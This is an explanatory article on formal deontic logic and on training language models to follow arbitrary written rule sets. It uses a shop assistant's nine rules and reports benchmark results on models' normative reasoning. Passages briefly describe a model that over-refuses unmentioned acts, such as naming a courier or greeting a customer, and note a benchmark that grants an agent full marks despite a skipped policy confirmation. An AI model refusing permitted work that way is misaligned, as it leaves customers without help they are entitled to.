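# Formal Norm Representation and the Training of Models to Follow Arbitrary Rule Sets

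## Norms, rule sets and what it means to follow them

A rule-following model is a learned model, usually a language model, that takes a set of written rules as part of its input and then acts under those rules or judges conduct by them. The rules may be a company's refund policy, a data-protection regulation or a forum's moderation code. They may also be entirely new to the model. If a company writes or amends a policy after the model has been trained, the model has to work out what the policy requires by reading it.

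Customer service is the standard example of acting. *τ-bench* (2024), an early benchmark for customer service agents, gives a model a written policy, software tools and a simulated customer with a request. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for business workflows and notes the difficulty that the software may let the agent carry out an operation the policy forbids. A guard model does the judging, deciding whether a conversation or an action breaks a supplied policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard model that takes a developer's policy and the content to classify under it. A traditional safety classifier instead learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

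Following a rule set is different from filtering out harmful content. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that in ordinary company business the user and the agent are both honest, and the failures are procedural, such as issuing a refund before checking who is asking for it.

Three older fields have studied what such rules contain. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Compliance checking developed around business processes. Hashmi, Governatori and colleagues, in *Are We Done with Business Process Compliance*, trace the demand for it to corporate scandals such as Enron and the laws that followed, including the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in the United States. Research on norm-governed agents came from computer science, where people wanted to specify how a system should behave and also reason about what happens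 when it doesn't. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, a survey of deontic logic and its applications, give the example of a library database with the constraint that borrowers ought to return books within three weeks. Borrowers can break that constraint, so a useful database has to record when they do.

### A shop's support assistant

Most of the structures that cause trouble fit into a very small rule set. Suppose an online shop gives its support assistant nine rules.

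- **R1.** Never disclose a customer's personal data.
- **R2.** You may disclose it to that customer once you have verified the customer's identity.
- **R3.** R2 does not apply while the account is under a fraud hold.
- **R4.** After a disclosure in breach of these rules, notify the privacy officer within 24 hours.
- **R5.** If that notice is late, suspend access to the account.
- **R6.** Order history counts as personal data.
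- **R7.** Keep the session recorded throughout.
- **R8.** You may offer a refund or a replacement.
- **R9.** Answer a regulator's request in full.

The invented shop's rules are ordinary. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, includes equivalents of R1 and R2 for a bank. The bank's representative, Riley, may look up an account to check a caller's answers, but must not read anything back, even the name on file, until the answers match.

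### Acting and judging

Write N for the rule set, s for the facts as they stand now, and h for the trace so far, meaning the ordered record of the agent's actions and of the states they produced. Acting then calls for one function and judging for another:

Allowed(N, s, h) = the set of actions the agent can take next without breaking a rule in N

Violated(N, s, h) = the set of rules in N that the conduct recorded in h has broken

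The rule set has to be an input because an act's deontic status depends on the code, and one shop may forbid an act that another requires. The facts have to be an input because a fraud hold changes what the assistant may tell the same customer. The history, which people are most tempted to leave out, has to be an input because two sessions can end with identical database records even if the agent verified identity before disclosing information in one and afterwards, or never, in the other. *τ-bench* acknowledges this kind of gap in its own scoring, where an agent can earn full marks even if it issued a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the policy demands.

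As a first approximation, an action belongs to Allowed if appending it to the trace adds no new breach to Violated, counting a second improper disclosure as a second breach of R1. Waiting has to count as an action, because an assistant that waits too long breaks R4. Allowed also has to exclude actions that are harmless now but make a later breach unavoidable. The set may be empty. For example, if a regulator asks for a customer's address, R9 requires an answer and R1 forbids it, and the nine rules don't rank one over the other.

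Even so, acting is harder than judging in one respect. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, separates two computational problems that roughly correspond to acting and judging. In the output problem, a program receives norms and a situation and has to generate the obligations in force. In the entailment problem, it also receives a candidate obligation and only has to check whether it follows. Steen observes that an agent equipped only for checking would have to guess which obligations might hold and test them one by one, and could miss an important one. The same holds for a model. A judge asked "did this disclosure break R1?" is told which rule to consider, while an assistant discussing a late parcel has to notice, unprompted, that R1 applies to its next sentence.

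Hashmi and colleagues sort the compliance literature by whether the check happens at design time, before a process runs; at run time; or afterwards, in an audit of the logs. Of the 79 papers they selected from 2000 to 2015, 28% dealt with design time, 32% with run time and 10% with auditing, and most of the rest took an organisational view. An auditor has the complete trace but is too late to prevent a violation. *PolicyGuard* proposes a run-time judge, placed between the agent and its tools, which can still stop an action but must decide before the trace is complete.

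### The kinds of norm

An obligation states what someone must do, a prohibition what someone must not do, and a permission what someone may do. The usual symbols are O, F and P. R7 and R9 are obligations, R1 is a prohibition, and R2 and R8 are permissions. R4 and R5 are what logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when someone has broken another rule. R3 is an exception that limits where R2 applies, and it requires or permits nothing on its own.

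R6, by contrast, is a constitutive rule, a rule about what counts as what. The philosopher John Searle gave such rules the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a piece of paper counts as a five-euro bill. Nobody can obey or disobey R6, and it has an effect only through the other rules that use the term "personal data".

A rule set can do without a constitutive rule in a single case by writing "personal data or order history" wherever "personal data" now stands. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre explain the drawback of this approach, using the example of a society in which fencing a field makes it one's property. The legislator can forbid entry to fenced fields directly, or can state that a fenced field counts as property and forbid trespass on property. Both designs yield the same violations, but only the second lets the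 legislator change the classification without rewriting every rule that depends on it.

The choice also affects how one writes an exception. Suppose people should be free to enter fenced fields beside a river. The legislator can permit entry to riverside property or declare that a riverside field is not property. Both let walkers in, but the second also stops every other property rule from applying to the field, which may well matter to the owner. Likewise, in the shop, permitting staff to read out order history is very different from deleting R6, which would leave nothing in the nine rules to stop the assistant from reading a customer's orders to a stranger.

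### Standard deontic logic

Georg Henrik von Wright (1956), in *Deontic Logic*, the paper that first appeared in 1951, took permission as the one undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its omission is forbidden. Later logicians usually start from obligation instead and define the others from it:

Pp = ¬O¬p  (p is permitted if its negation is not obligatory)

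Fp = O¬p  (p is forbidden if its negation is obligatory)

The system that became the common reference point, standard deontic logic, adds two axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → Pp

Under K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. For example, if it ought to be that the assistant lists every order whenever it answers the regulator, and it ought to be that the assistant answers the regulator, then it ought to be that it lists every order. Under D, whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. A rule of inference also makes every logical truth obligatory. Von Wright himself rejected that idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the rule as mostly a technical convenience.

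The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For any given world, some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything in them goes as the given world's norms demand. Op is true if p holds in all of those ideal worlds, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. For example, when a call begins and the assistant has not identified the caller, the shop records the session in every ideal world, and the assistant gives out the customer's address in none. In some ideal worlds the assistant offers a refund, in others a replacement, and in others neither. So recording is obligatory, disclosing the address is forbidden, and offering a refund is permitted but not obligatory.

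D holds because the semantics requires at least one ideal world, so if p is true in all ideal worlds, it is true in some. Without this requirement, if there were no ideal worlds, everything would be trivially obligatory, since there would be no counterexample, and nothing would be permitted.

The logic of necessity normally includes the axiom that whatever is necessary is true. Deontic logic deliberately omits the counterpart, that whatever is obligatory happens, because it has to allow for people breaking rules. Von Wright stressed that someone's performing an act implies nothing about whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

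Standard deontic logic is still used in practice. *PolicyKG* (2026), a system that translates institutional policies into machine-checkable form, adopts its axioms and writes "Students must register before classes begin" as ∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))). R1 has the same form, with F in place of O.

Defining P as "not obligatory not" is somewhat questionable, though. Under that definition, the shop's assistant may do anything the rules don't forbid, and R8 has no effect because no other rule forbids refunds. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2003) call this negative permission and distinguish it from positive permission, which a code grants explicitly or which follows from something it grants explicitly. Some policy languages for software agents do not build in this definition. *AOPL*, the language used in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*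 (2025), does not assume that an agent must avoid actions the policy does not permit. A policy author who wants that equivalence has to add it as a rule.

### What fixes the correct answer

We can call a model's verdict wrong only if there is a correct one, and the text of the rules alone does not always determine it. A reference semantics, a formal account of the rule set, determines the correct answer for each case.

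Standard deontic logic is an awkward source of semantics for norms because it assigns truth values to its formulas. Makinson and van der Torre observe that people can respect or flout a norm, but that it makes no sense to call a norm true or false. A common reply, which McNamara and Prakken credit to Carlos Alchourrón, separates norms from propositions about norms. "Never disclose personal data" is a norm and has no truth value, while "Under this shop's rules, disclosure is forbidden" is a proposition about a norm and is either true or false. The distinction matters for a judge because it should be possible to describe an inconsistent rule set consistently. For example, a model can report that R1 and R9 conflict over a regulator's request without contradicting itself.

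In Makinson and van der Torre's input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), read as "in situation a, x ought to be the case". A rule set takes a description of the situation as input and outputs obligations, much like the functions defined earlier. Roughly, a rule is violated when it outputs x and x is false.

But there are several such devices, and they can give different results. Suppose the shop also had one rule requiring a refund within 14 days if the customer paid by card, and another requiring the same if the customer paid by voucher. The records show that the customer paid in one of these two ways but not which. In the simplest version of the logic, the assistant has no obligation to refund within 14 days, because neither condition is known to hold, but in the version that reasons by cases, it does. Most people would side with reasoning by cases here.

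Other differences are harder to settle by intuition. Suppose another rule requires the assistant to open a file whenever it notifies the privacy officer, and the assistant is obliged to notify but has not yet done so. The assistant already has a duty to open a file only in the versions that reuse obligations as inputs, as if they were facts. Steen counts seven distinct operations in this family, before any provision for conflicts or for situations in which someone has already broken a rule.

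Whoever marks a model's answers therefore chooses among these readings, knowingly or not. *τ-bench* hides the choice by writing each task so that the policy allows only one outcome. This is sensible test design, but somebody first had to work out what the policy implied. Human labels can also settle which answers are correct, but only for the cases that people have labelled. When two labellers disagree, the labels alone do not show which rule they read differently.

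### Two cases that a flat list gets wrong

Two short sessions are enough to show the problem with the simplest reading of a rule set, which treats it as a list of separate instructions and checks the conduct against each one on its own.

In one, a customer who has passed the identity check and whose account is under no hold asks which delivery address the shop has on file, and the assistant reads it out. R1 forbids disclosing personal data, which includes addresses, but R2 lifts the prohibition in this situation, so there is no breach. A reader who applies R1 alone will wrongly find one. That reader will then look for a notice to the privacy officer, find that nobody sent one within 24 hours, and wrongly conclude under R5 that the shop should have locked the customer out.

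In the other, a customer passes the identity check while the account is under a fraud hold, and asks for a list of past orders. The assistant reads out the list, which breaks R1. Order history counts as personal data under R6, and R2 does not apply during the hold under R3, so the prohibition in R1 stands. The 24-hour period under R4 has started. Checking each rule separately would miss the violation. R1 concerns personal data and does not mention orders. R2 is a permission, which nobody can violate. R3 and R6 neither require nor forbid anything by themselves, and R4 concerns breaches, of which there seem to be none when the other rules are read separately.

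Two policies for combining the flat list's separate verdicts each get one of the sessions wrong, because whether R1 applies depends on R2, and whether R2 applies depends on R3. If a matching permission always beats a prohibition, the reader correctly allows the delivery address but also wrongly allows the order list, since the customer passed the identity check that R2 requires. If a prohibition always wins, a reader who knows that orders are personal data correctly withholds the order list but wrongly withholds the delivery address too.

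*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) makes a related criticism of software that enforces policies from flat lists, which it says fails to separate what an agent may do from what follows from allowing it. A bare "allow" or "deny" on the order list can't express that the assistant now owes a notice. R4 can't be evaluated from the facts of the session alone, because its condition is that a disclosure was in breach, which has to be decided under the other rules. To judge correctly, a judge has to decide, in order, what the order list counts as, whether R2 is available, whether R1 still applies, and whether anyone owes the privacy officer a notice.

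## Inferences about what is required and what is permitted

A rule set never states the status of every act that matters, so a reader has to infer some statuses from others. If the shop's assistant must keep the session recorded, then it may record the session, and the shop doesn't need a tenth rule to permit this. Deontic logic matches ordinary understanding in simple cases like this one, but not when a rule contains the word "or". The logic also needs an extra distinction to handle acts that no rule mentions.

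### The square of statuses

The traditional scheme uses the three statuses already introduced and adds a fourth. An act is omissible if one may leave it undone.

| Status | Formula | Examples from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Op | keeping the session recorded |
| Forbidden | O¬p | reading a customer's address to a stranger |
| Permitted | ¬O¬p | offering a refund; keeping the session recorded |
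| Omissible | ¬Op | offering a refund; reading a customer's address to a stranger |

Logicians draw obligatory, forbidden, permitted and omissible as the corners of a square. Obligatory and omissible are opposites, so exactly one of them applies to any act, and the same goes for forbidden and permitted. Whatever is obligatory is also permitted, and whatever is forbidden is also omissible. An act that is both permitted and omissible, like offering a refund, is optional.

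The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, once we define the other statuses from obligation, the square's relations amount to the assumption that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. The clash between R1 and R9 over a regulator's request breaks that assumption, so in that case we can't safely infer "may" from "must".

Policies also mix "must" with the weaker "should", and the square does not distinguish them. It makes sense to tell a colleague that they can skip a meeting but ought to attend. If "ought" means O, though, the advice becomes P¬p ∧ Op, where p is attending, and this is a contradiction because P¬p is equivalent to ¬Op. "May" therefore seems to pair with "must" and not with "ought". If the shop added "you should offer a replacement before a refund", somebody would have to decide whether the assistant must follow that rule or is only advised to.

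### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross described an inference that has troubled deontic logic ever since. From "it is obligatory to post the letter", standard deontic logic derives "it is obligatory to post the letter or burn it". With p for posting and q for burning, the derivation takes three steps:

p → (p ∨ q)  (a logical truth)

O(p → (p ∨ q))  (logical truths are obligatory)

Op → O(p ∨ q)  (by axiom K)

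If the sender posts the letter in every ideal world, then "the sender posts it or burns it" is also true in every ideal world. By the same reasoning, R7 obliges the shop's assistant to keep the session recorded or delete the recording.

This does little harm as long as the original obligation is also considered, because someone who burns the letter fulfils the derived obligation but still violates the original one. It causes problems when a program handles the derived obligation separately. A planner that received only "post it or burn it" could choose to burn the letter, and a judge that scored an agent by the share of its obligations it had met would give it some credit for doing so.

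Some philosophers defend the inference. Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that it sounds wrong only because nobody who knew that the letter had to be posted would bother to make the weaker claim. The main repair is to give up the principle behind the derivation, called inheritance, which says that if p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq.

Inheritance also produces the Good Samaritan paradox, in which a duty to help a robbery victim implies that the robbery was obligatory. The same problem arises if it ought to be the case that the assistant reports the improper disclosure that took place. The assistant can report that disclosure only if it took place, so by inheritance the disclosure ought to have taken place.

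But dropping inheritance altogether would also lose the inference from "verify the caller's identity and record the session" to "record the session", which a reader of rules can hardly do without. One semantics without inheritance directly lists the propositions that are obligatory in a given world, so posting can be on the list while "posting or burning" is not. Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics interprets a command through the actions that exactly comply with it. Burning complies with "post it or burn it" but not with "post it", which explains why the two commands feel so different.

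### Free choice permission

Under R8, the assistant may offer a refund or a replacement. A reader would conclude that it may offer a refund and that it may offer a replacement, but neither conclusion follows in standard deontic logic. P(refund ∨ replacement) is true if at least one ideal world contains a refund or a replacement. If the ideal worlds contain replacements but never refunds, P(refund ∨ replacement) is true and P(refund) is false.

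The obvious fix is to add the missing inference as an axiom, P(p ∨ q) → Pp, and likewise for q. Unfortunately that permits everything:

Pp → P(p ∨ q)  (already valid in standard deontic logic)

P(p ∨ q) → Pq  (the new axiom)

Pp → Pq  (by combining the two)

Free choice implies that if the assistant may offer a refund, it may do anything at all, including reading out a stranger's address. It also makes Ross's paradox worse, because an obligation to post the letter or burn it implies a permission to post it or burn it, and free choice turns that into a permission to burn it.

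The usual practical fix is to translate R8 as P(refund) ∧ P(replacement), writing the English "or" as "and" between two permissions. This permits each option but leaves open whether the assistant may offer both, since Pp and Pq do not imply P(p ∧ q). The translator must also recognise which sentences grant a choice. A colleague who says "we may offer a refund or a replacement, I can't remember which" is reporting ignorance rather than granting one.

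Another approach redefines permission so that an act is permitted only if every way of doing it ends without a violation. Free choice then follows, because every way of offering a refund is also a way of offering a refund or a replacement. But this definition is too strict for most rule sets. An assistant could offer a refund and read out someone else's address in the same message, so offering a refund would not count as permitted.

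Researchers also disagree about whether free choice is part of the sentence's meaning or whether listeners add it. On the standard view it is an implicature, a conclusion the listener draws from the speaker's choice of words. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) notes that experiments with human subjects have challenged that account, and Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, find no clear consensus among the competing theories.

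Similarly, listeners who hear "you may take the train" conclude that they are also permitted not to take it. This doesn't follow in the logic, where an action can be both permitted and obligatory. For example, R2 lets the assistant disclose data to a verified customer. If the shop added a rule that verified customers must receive their delivery address on request, R2 would still be true, but a model that had interpreted R2 as "you need not disclose" would wrongly treat the two rules as contradictory.

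### Weak and strong permission

An act has negative (or weak) permission if no rule forbids it, and positive (or strong) permission if a rule permits it. The two kinds often coincide, but they behave differently when the rules change.

Suppose a customer asks which courier the shop uses. None of the nine rules mentions couriers, so naming the courier is weakly but not strongly permitted. If the shop then adds the rule "never name the courier", the permission disappears, and no conflict arises because no rule had granted it.

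R2 behaves differently. Suppose a verified customer, whose account is under no fraud hold, asks for the card number on file. R2 grants the disclosure and lifts the prohibition in R1, so the disclosure is permitted in both senses. Now the shop adds R10, "never read out a full card number". This prohibition ends the weak permission, but the strong permission remains because nobody has repealed R2. The rule set now grants and forbids the same act, so a reader must rank R2 and R10 to decide what the assistant should do. R10 seems to take priority here because it is more specific, but the definition of permission doesn't provide that ranking.

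A model that recognises only weak permission will follow R10 without detecting that the rule contradicts an earlier grant of permission. The shop's managers might want to know about the contradiction, particularly if they had promised customers access to their own data.

A model that recognises only strong permission treats anything the rules don't explicitly permit as prohibited. It refuses to name the courier, and if it were consistent it would also refuse to greet the customer, since no rule permits that either. As a judge, it reports violations but can't name the rule the agent broke. This default does suit some settings, such as many file access control systems.

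The opposite mistake is to treat a permission as a requirement. An assistant that makes this mistake offers a refund to someone who only asked about opening hours, or reads personal data to every customer who passes the identity check. A judge who makes it marks down every session in which the assistant didn't offer a refund. Both mistakes remove actions from the allowed set defined earlier. Treating silence as prohibition removes acts that the rules never mention, while treating a permission as a requirement removes the option of not using it.

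### Single inferences in language models

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested eleven of these inferences one at a time. Each problem has a premise, such as "You are not required to attend the meeting", and a hypothesis, such as "You are permitted not to attend the meeting". The model answers whether the hypothesis follows. They used 640 normative problems and five models released in 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4.

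GPT-4o did best, scoring 84.2% without examples and 97.0% when the prompt included one worked example of each pattern. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference, at 85.3%.

Much of the gain from examples probably comes from showing the model how the researchers grade contested inferences. A quarter of the problems concern Ross's inference, free choice, and the step from "you may learn to sing" to "you may learn to sing or dance". The researchers graded these by ordinary intuition, which conflicts here with standard deontic logic, and one of the worked examples showed that an obligation to post a letter does not imply an obligation to post or burn it. Going by the scores for individual patterns, GPT-4o rose from 65% to 100% on the contested problems and from 90.6% to 96.0% on the rest, so the contested problems account for about two-thirds of the improvement.

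The most prominent failure in the study is on the step from "must" to "may", the simplest inference in the square. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted it in only 56.7% of problems, although it always accepted the logically equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording of the problems helps explain the difference. One of the five phrasings of permission was "you can choose to", and GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", on the ground that a choice implies freedom to do otherwise. This is a reasonable reading of the English, and arguably the better one.

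The disputed phrasing, "can choose to", probably doesn't explain every error. If the five phrasings were spread evenly, about 12 of the 60 problems would use it, but GPT-4o missed 26. With worked examples it missed 11, roughly the number expected if only the disputed phrasing still caused errors. A fair version of the test would drop that phrasing or score it separately.

The models mostly avoided treating a permission as a requirement, at least in single sentences. Four of the five never inferred "you are required to help others" from "it is permissible to help others", and the same four never took "not required" to mean "not allowed". They had more difficulty with permission to refrain. Llama 3.3 70B wrongly inferred "must not" from "allowed not to" in 30% of problems, and Phi-4 did so in 33%.

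### Content that contradicts common sense

The content of a rule also affected the answers. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94.0% when the sentences fitted common sense, 87.3% when they contained made-up words, and 72.3% when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". The comparison is slightly unfair because the contested Ross problems, on which GPT-4o did badly, have no versions that fit common sense. Excluding those problems raises the last figure to 77.0%, still 17 points below the score for sentences that fitted common sense. Ozeki and colleagues report that Phi-4, unlike the other models, did better on content that contradicted common sense, but its scores for individual patterns show the same gap as in the other models.

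A good part of the gap comes from the inference from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to". GPT-4o always made this inference when the content was sensible, but only 45% of the time when it wasn't. This is a practical weakness in a rule-following model because companies write surprising rules. A shop may have legal reasons to forbid its staff from apologising, and the assistant has to draw the same conclusions from that rule as from a rule against shouting.

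The 2025 study also included 480 normative syllogisms, where the models had trouble with negation. In one invalid pattern, first-year students must submit an assignment, Mia is not a first-year student, and the conclusion is that she need not submit one. That doesn't follow, because another rule may require her to. Similarly, the shop's assistant can't conclude that it may keep quiet just because one disclosure rule's condition isn't met.

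### Newer models

The same group's 2026 study covers more recent models, and its results go partly in the other direction. Ozeki and colleagues used 200 problems in ten patterns to compare four reasoning models (two sizes of gpt-oss, plus the thinking versions of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen3) with three non-reasoning models. Both kinds scored at or near 100% where formal logic and everyday judgement agree that an inference is good. Where the two disagree, the reasoning models' answers tended to match formal logic. The figures below show how often the answers matched everyday judgement on the three deontic patterns.

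| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning, step by step | Non-reasoning, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "must A" to "must A or B" (Ross) | No | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| "may A or B" to "may A" (free choice) | Yes | 36.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| "may A" to "may also not A" | Yes | 16.3% | 38.3% | 53.3% |

So in nearly two-thirds of the free-choice problems, the reasoning models did not accept an inference that ordinary readers take for granted. In the shop this would hardly matter for R8, since no rule forbids refunds, but it would matter for a permission that has to lift a prohibition. If a rule said "with a manager's approval you may disclose the address or the phone number", an assistant that read it the same way would conclude that R1 still barred it from disclosing either one.

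There are two reasons for caution. First, the prompt asked only whether one statement "follows from" another, which a model trained on mathematics may well interpret as a question about formal logic. Second, the everyday answers come from the literature and the researchers' own annotation, not from a large survey of human readers.

Telling the models which reading to use helped, but unevenly. The researchers scored each model from −1 (always everyday) to +1 (always formal) across all the patterns where the two readings differ, including some unrelated to norms. The larger gpt-oss model scored 0.75 by default, 0.97 when told to use strict formal logic, and −0.01 when told to use everyday interpretation. A policy author would do better to write two separate permissions than to rely on an instruction about how to read "or". All seven models are open-weight, so these results are weak evidence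 about the strongest closed models of 2026.

*ModalBench*, also from 2026, tests formal skill directly with 1,500 problems in five modal logics, including deontic logic. A program verified the answers against the possible-worlds semantics. The three models tested scored between 73% and 91% when they reasoned step by step. The highest score, 95.9%, came from the strongest model answering without examples. Two of the three did better on problems told as stories than on problems written in symbols, and for Qwen3-235B the difference was 18.4 percentage points.

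In *ModalBench*, models typically erred by assuming a stronger logic than the problem specified. They over-applied a principle that, in deontic terms, means that if something is permitted, it is obligatory that it be permitted. Few company policies nest permissions inside obligations like this, so the error probably matters less for a shop's assistant than the treatment of "or". But it shows that models carry over assumptions about which logic applies.

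Scores fall sharply when the rules get longer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks built from real American rules, including those of immigration administration. The best result on the hard subset of the numerical tax problems was 44.4%. Those tasks also require arithmetic and a lot of reading, so the low scores can't be attributed to difficulty with deontic inference alone.

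### Words such as "must"

Single words provide much of the evidence about a sentence's force, and models may rely on them too heavily. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took 445 sentences about duties and 445 everyday sentences that express none, and inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o said yes to 2% of the everyday sentences without such a word and 98% with one. Negated forms such as "must not" had the same effect.

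The wording of the question explains part of this result. "Deontic" can mean "containing the vocabulary of obligation", and in that sense "yes" is correct for any sentence with "must" in it. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o's rate on the everyday sentences fell almost to zero, though several other models still showed the effect.

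On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people rated the everyday sentences with the added word 3.33 on average, while GPT-4o rated them 4.90. For the sentences about duties without any such word, people's average was 3.11 and GPT-4o's was 0.30. The second gap seems more worrying for rule sets, because many binding rules contain no modal verb. R7 is an imperative, and many manuals use the plain present tense, as in "the agent verifies the caller's identity before opening the account".

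The bias is fairly easy to reduce. Giving models two positive and two negative examples and asking for reasoning cut the average rate of "yes" answers on everyday sentences containing a modal word from 88% to 28%. The researchers also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone is unable to meet an obligation and asked whether compliance was still mandatory. The added words made no consistent difference in these scenarios, which suggests that the bias affects how models label sentences more than how they reason about a situation.

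Models also use words such as "must" and "should" less often in their own writing than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) counted these words in advice from humans and from eleven models. The human advisers used them about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words, and the models 13 to 34 times. If models did the same when summarizing policies, a requirement could sound like a suggestion to an employee, but the study did not measure summaries.

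### Finding the cases that could break a rule

A judge also has to know which cases to examine. Psychologists study this with the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Participants see a rule and one side of each of four cards, then pick the cards they need to turn over to check the rule. For "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the right choices are the card showing blood and the card showing no gloves. Fewer than 10% of people choose correctly when the rule links arbitrary letters and numbers, but many more do when the rule is about conduct.

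Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open-weight models 80 problems with deontic rules and 80 with descriptive ones. Every model did better on the deontic rules, by between 5 and 41 percentage points. The larger gpt-oss model scored 100% on them without examples and 70% on the descriptive rules, while Gemma 3 4B scored 17.5% and 12.5%. Familiar content, rather than the word "must", could explain some or all of the difference, because the deontic rules make practical sense while the descriptive ones deliberately pair unrelated things.

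The weaker models tended to pick cards showing what the rule mentions, whether or not the rule negates it. In compliance checking, this tendency, called matching bias, makes a broken prohibition easier to find than a neglected duty. The card that violates "must not disclose" shows a disclosure, which the rule mentions, while the card that violates "must record" shows a missing recording, which the rule doesn't mention. The smaller gpt-oss model picked the violating card 92.5% of the time for "must not" rules and 47.5% for "must" rules, and Llama 3.3 70B picked it 100% and 47.5% of the time. The other three reasoning models picked it every time for both kinds of rule.

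An agent that has to act faces the reverse difficulty with prohibitions, because it may understand one and still violate it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) observes that models can show signs of having understood a negative instruction while only partly suppressing what it rules out. An assistant could therefore draw every correct conclusion from R1 and still read out the address.

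## Exceptions, priorities and conflicts between rules

R1 forbids disclosure outright, and R2 and R3 change when it applies. Many written policies work this way, stating a general rule first and its exceptions afterwards, sometimes several pages later. When an exception applies, acting against the rule's text is not a violation, whereas a rule like R4 applies only after someone has committed a violation.

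### Why "if A then B" cannot carry an exception

In classical logic, if A → B is true, then (A ∧ C) → B is also true for any C. More generally, classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never invalidates a conclusion.

If a translator writes R1 as "personal → forbidden", it follows that disclosing personal data to a verified customer is forbidden. Adding R2 as "(personal ∧ verified) → ¬forbidden" doesn't cancel that conclusion. For a verified customer, a program now derives both that disclosure is forbidden and that it isn't, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) takes an old example of the problem from Plato's *Republic*, where people ought to return what they have borrowed, but not a weapon to a lender who has since gone mad.

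The translator can avoid the contradiction by building the exceptions into the condition:

personal ∧ ¬(verified ∧ ¬hold) → forbidden

This may be enough for a finished rule set and a complete set of facts. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) uses this approach for chains of exceptions. In a typical chain, A is the basic requirement, B exempts an applicant from it, C cancels that exemption, and D excuses the applicant whatever else is true. The paper's software converts the chain into (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D ∨ A, which is true exactly when the applicant passes, and a solver evaluates it.

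But every new exception means rewriting the formula for R1, so whoever adds one has to find all the rules it affects. The formula also gives no result when a fact is missing. If nobody has recorded whether the account is under a fraud hold, a program can derive neither "hold" nor "¬hold", so it can't determine whether the assistant may answer a verified customer. People usually assume that no exception applies until they have reason to think one does.

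### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible logic builds that presumption into the rules. In the version that Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, set out, a theory has five kinds of component:

- Facts, which are beyond dispute in the case at hand.
- Strict rules, written with →, which have no exceptions. R6 is one: order history → personal data.
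- Defeasible rules, written with ⇒, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them.
- Defeaters, written with ⇝, which can block a conclusion but never support one.
- A superiority relation, written with >, which ranks pairs of conflicting rules and must not run in a circle.

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a deontic version of this logic to supervise learning agents. Each rule is marked O if it concerns obligations or C if it concerns what counts as what. A permission that makes an exception to a prohibition is represented as a defeater, because it removes the prohibition without requiring anything.

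Neufeld's example is a traffic code that forbids drivers from proceeding at a red light but permits them to turn right if it is safe. A program can't identify the permission as an exception unless another rule states that turning right counts as proceeding. It also needs a rule for what counts as unsafe, such as moving within a metre of another object.

In this notation, R1, R2 and R3 become four rules:

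r1: personal ⇒O ¬disclose

r2a: verified ⇒C cleared

r2b: cleared ⇝O disclose

r3: hold ⇝C ¬cleared

"Cleared" is a new term meaning that R2 is available to this customer. R2 needs two lines because R3 limits when R2 applies but does not regulate disclosure itself.

A conclusion q is defeasibly provable, written +∂q, if the facts and strict rules already prove it. Otherwise, it has to meet three conditions:

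1. The facts and strict rules do not prove the opposite of q.
2. At least one strict or defeasible rule for q applies, meaning that all of its conditions are provable.
3. Every rule for the opposite of q, including every defeater, either has a condition that the procedure has refuted or is weaker than some applicable strict or defeasible rule for q.

If an exhaustive search shows that no such proof exists, the procedure has refuted q, written −∂q. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, describe this structure as an argument in which someone puts forward a rule for the conclusion and every counterargument must be either inapplicable or weaker.

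### Four cases by hand

Suppose someone asks for the delivery address on a customer's account. The address is personal data, so "personal" is a fact and r1 applies in all four cases. The only opposing rule is r2b, so the outcome depends on whether anything establishes "cleared".

Without verification, r2a can't establish "cleared", because it requires "verified", which is not a fact and which no rule supports. No other rule could establish "cleared". The procedure therefore refutes "verified", then "cleared", and discards r2b. No remaining rule opposes r1, so disclosure is forbidden.

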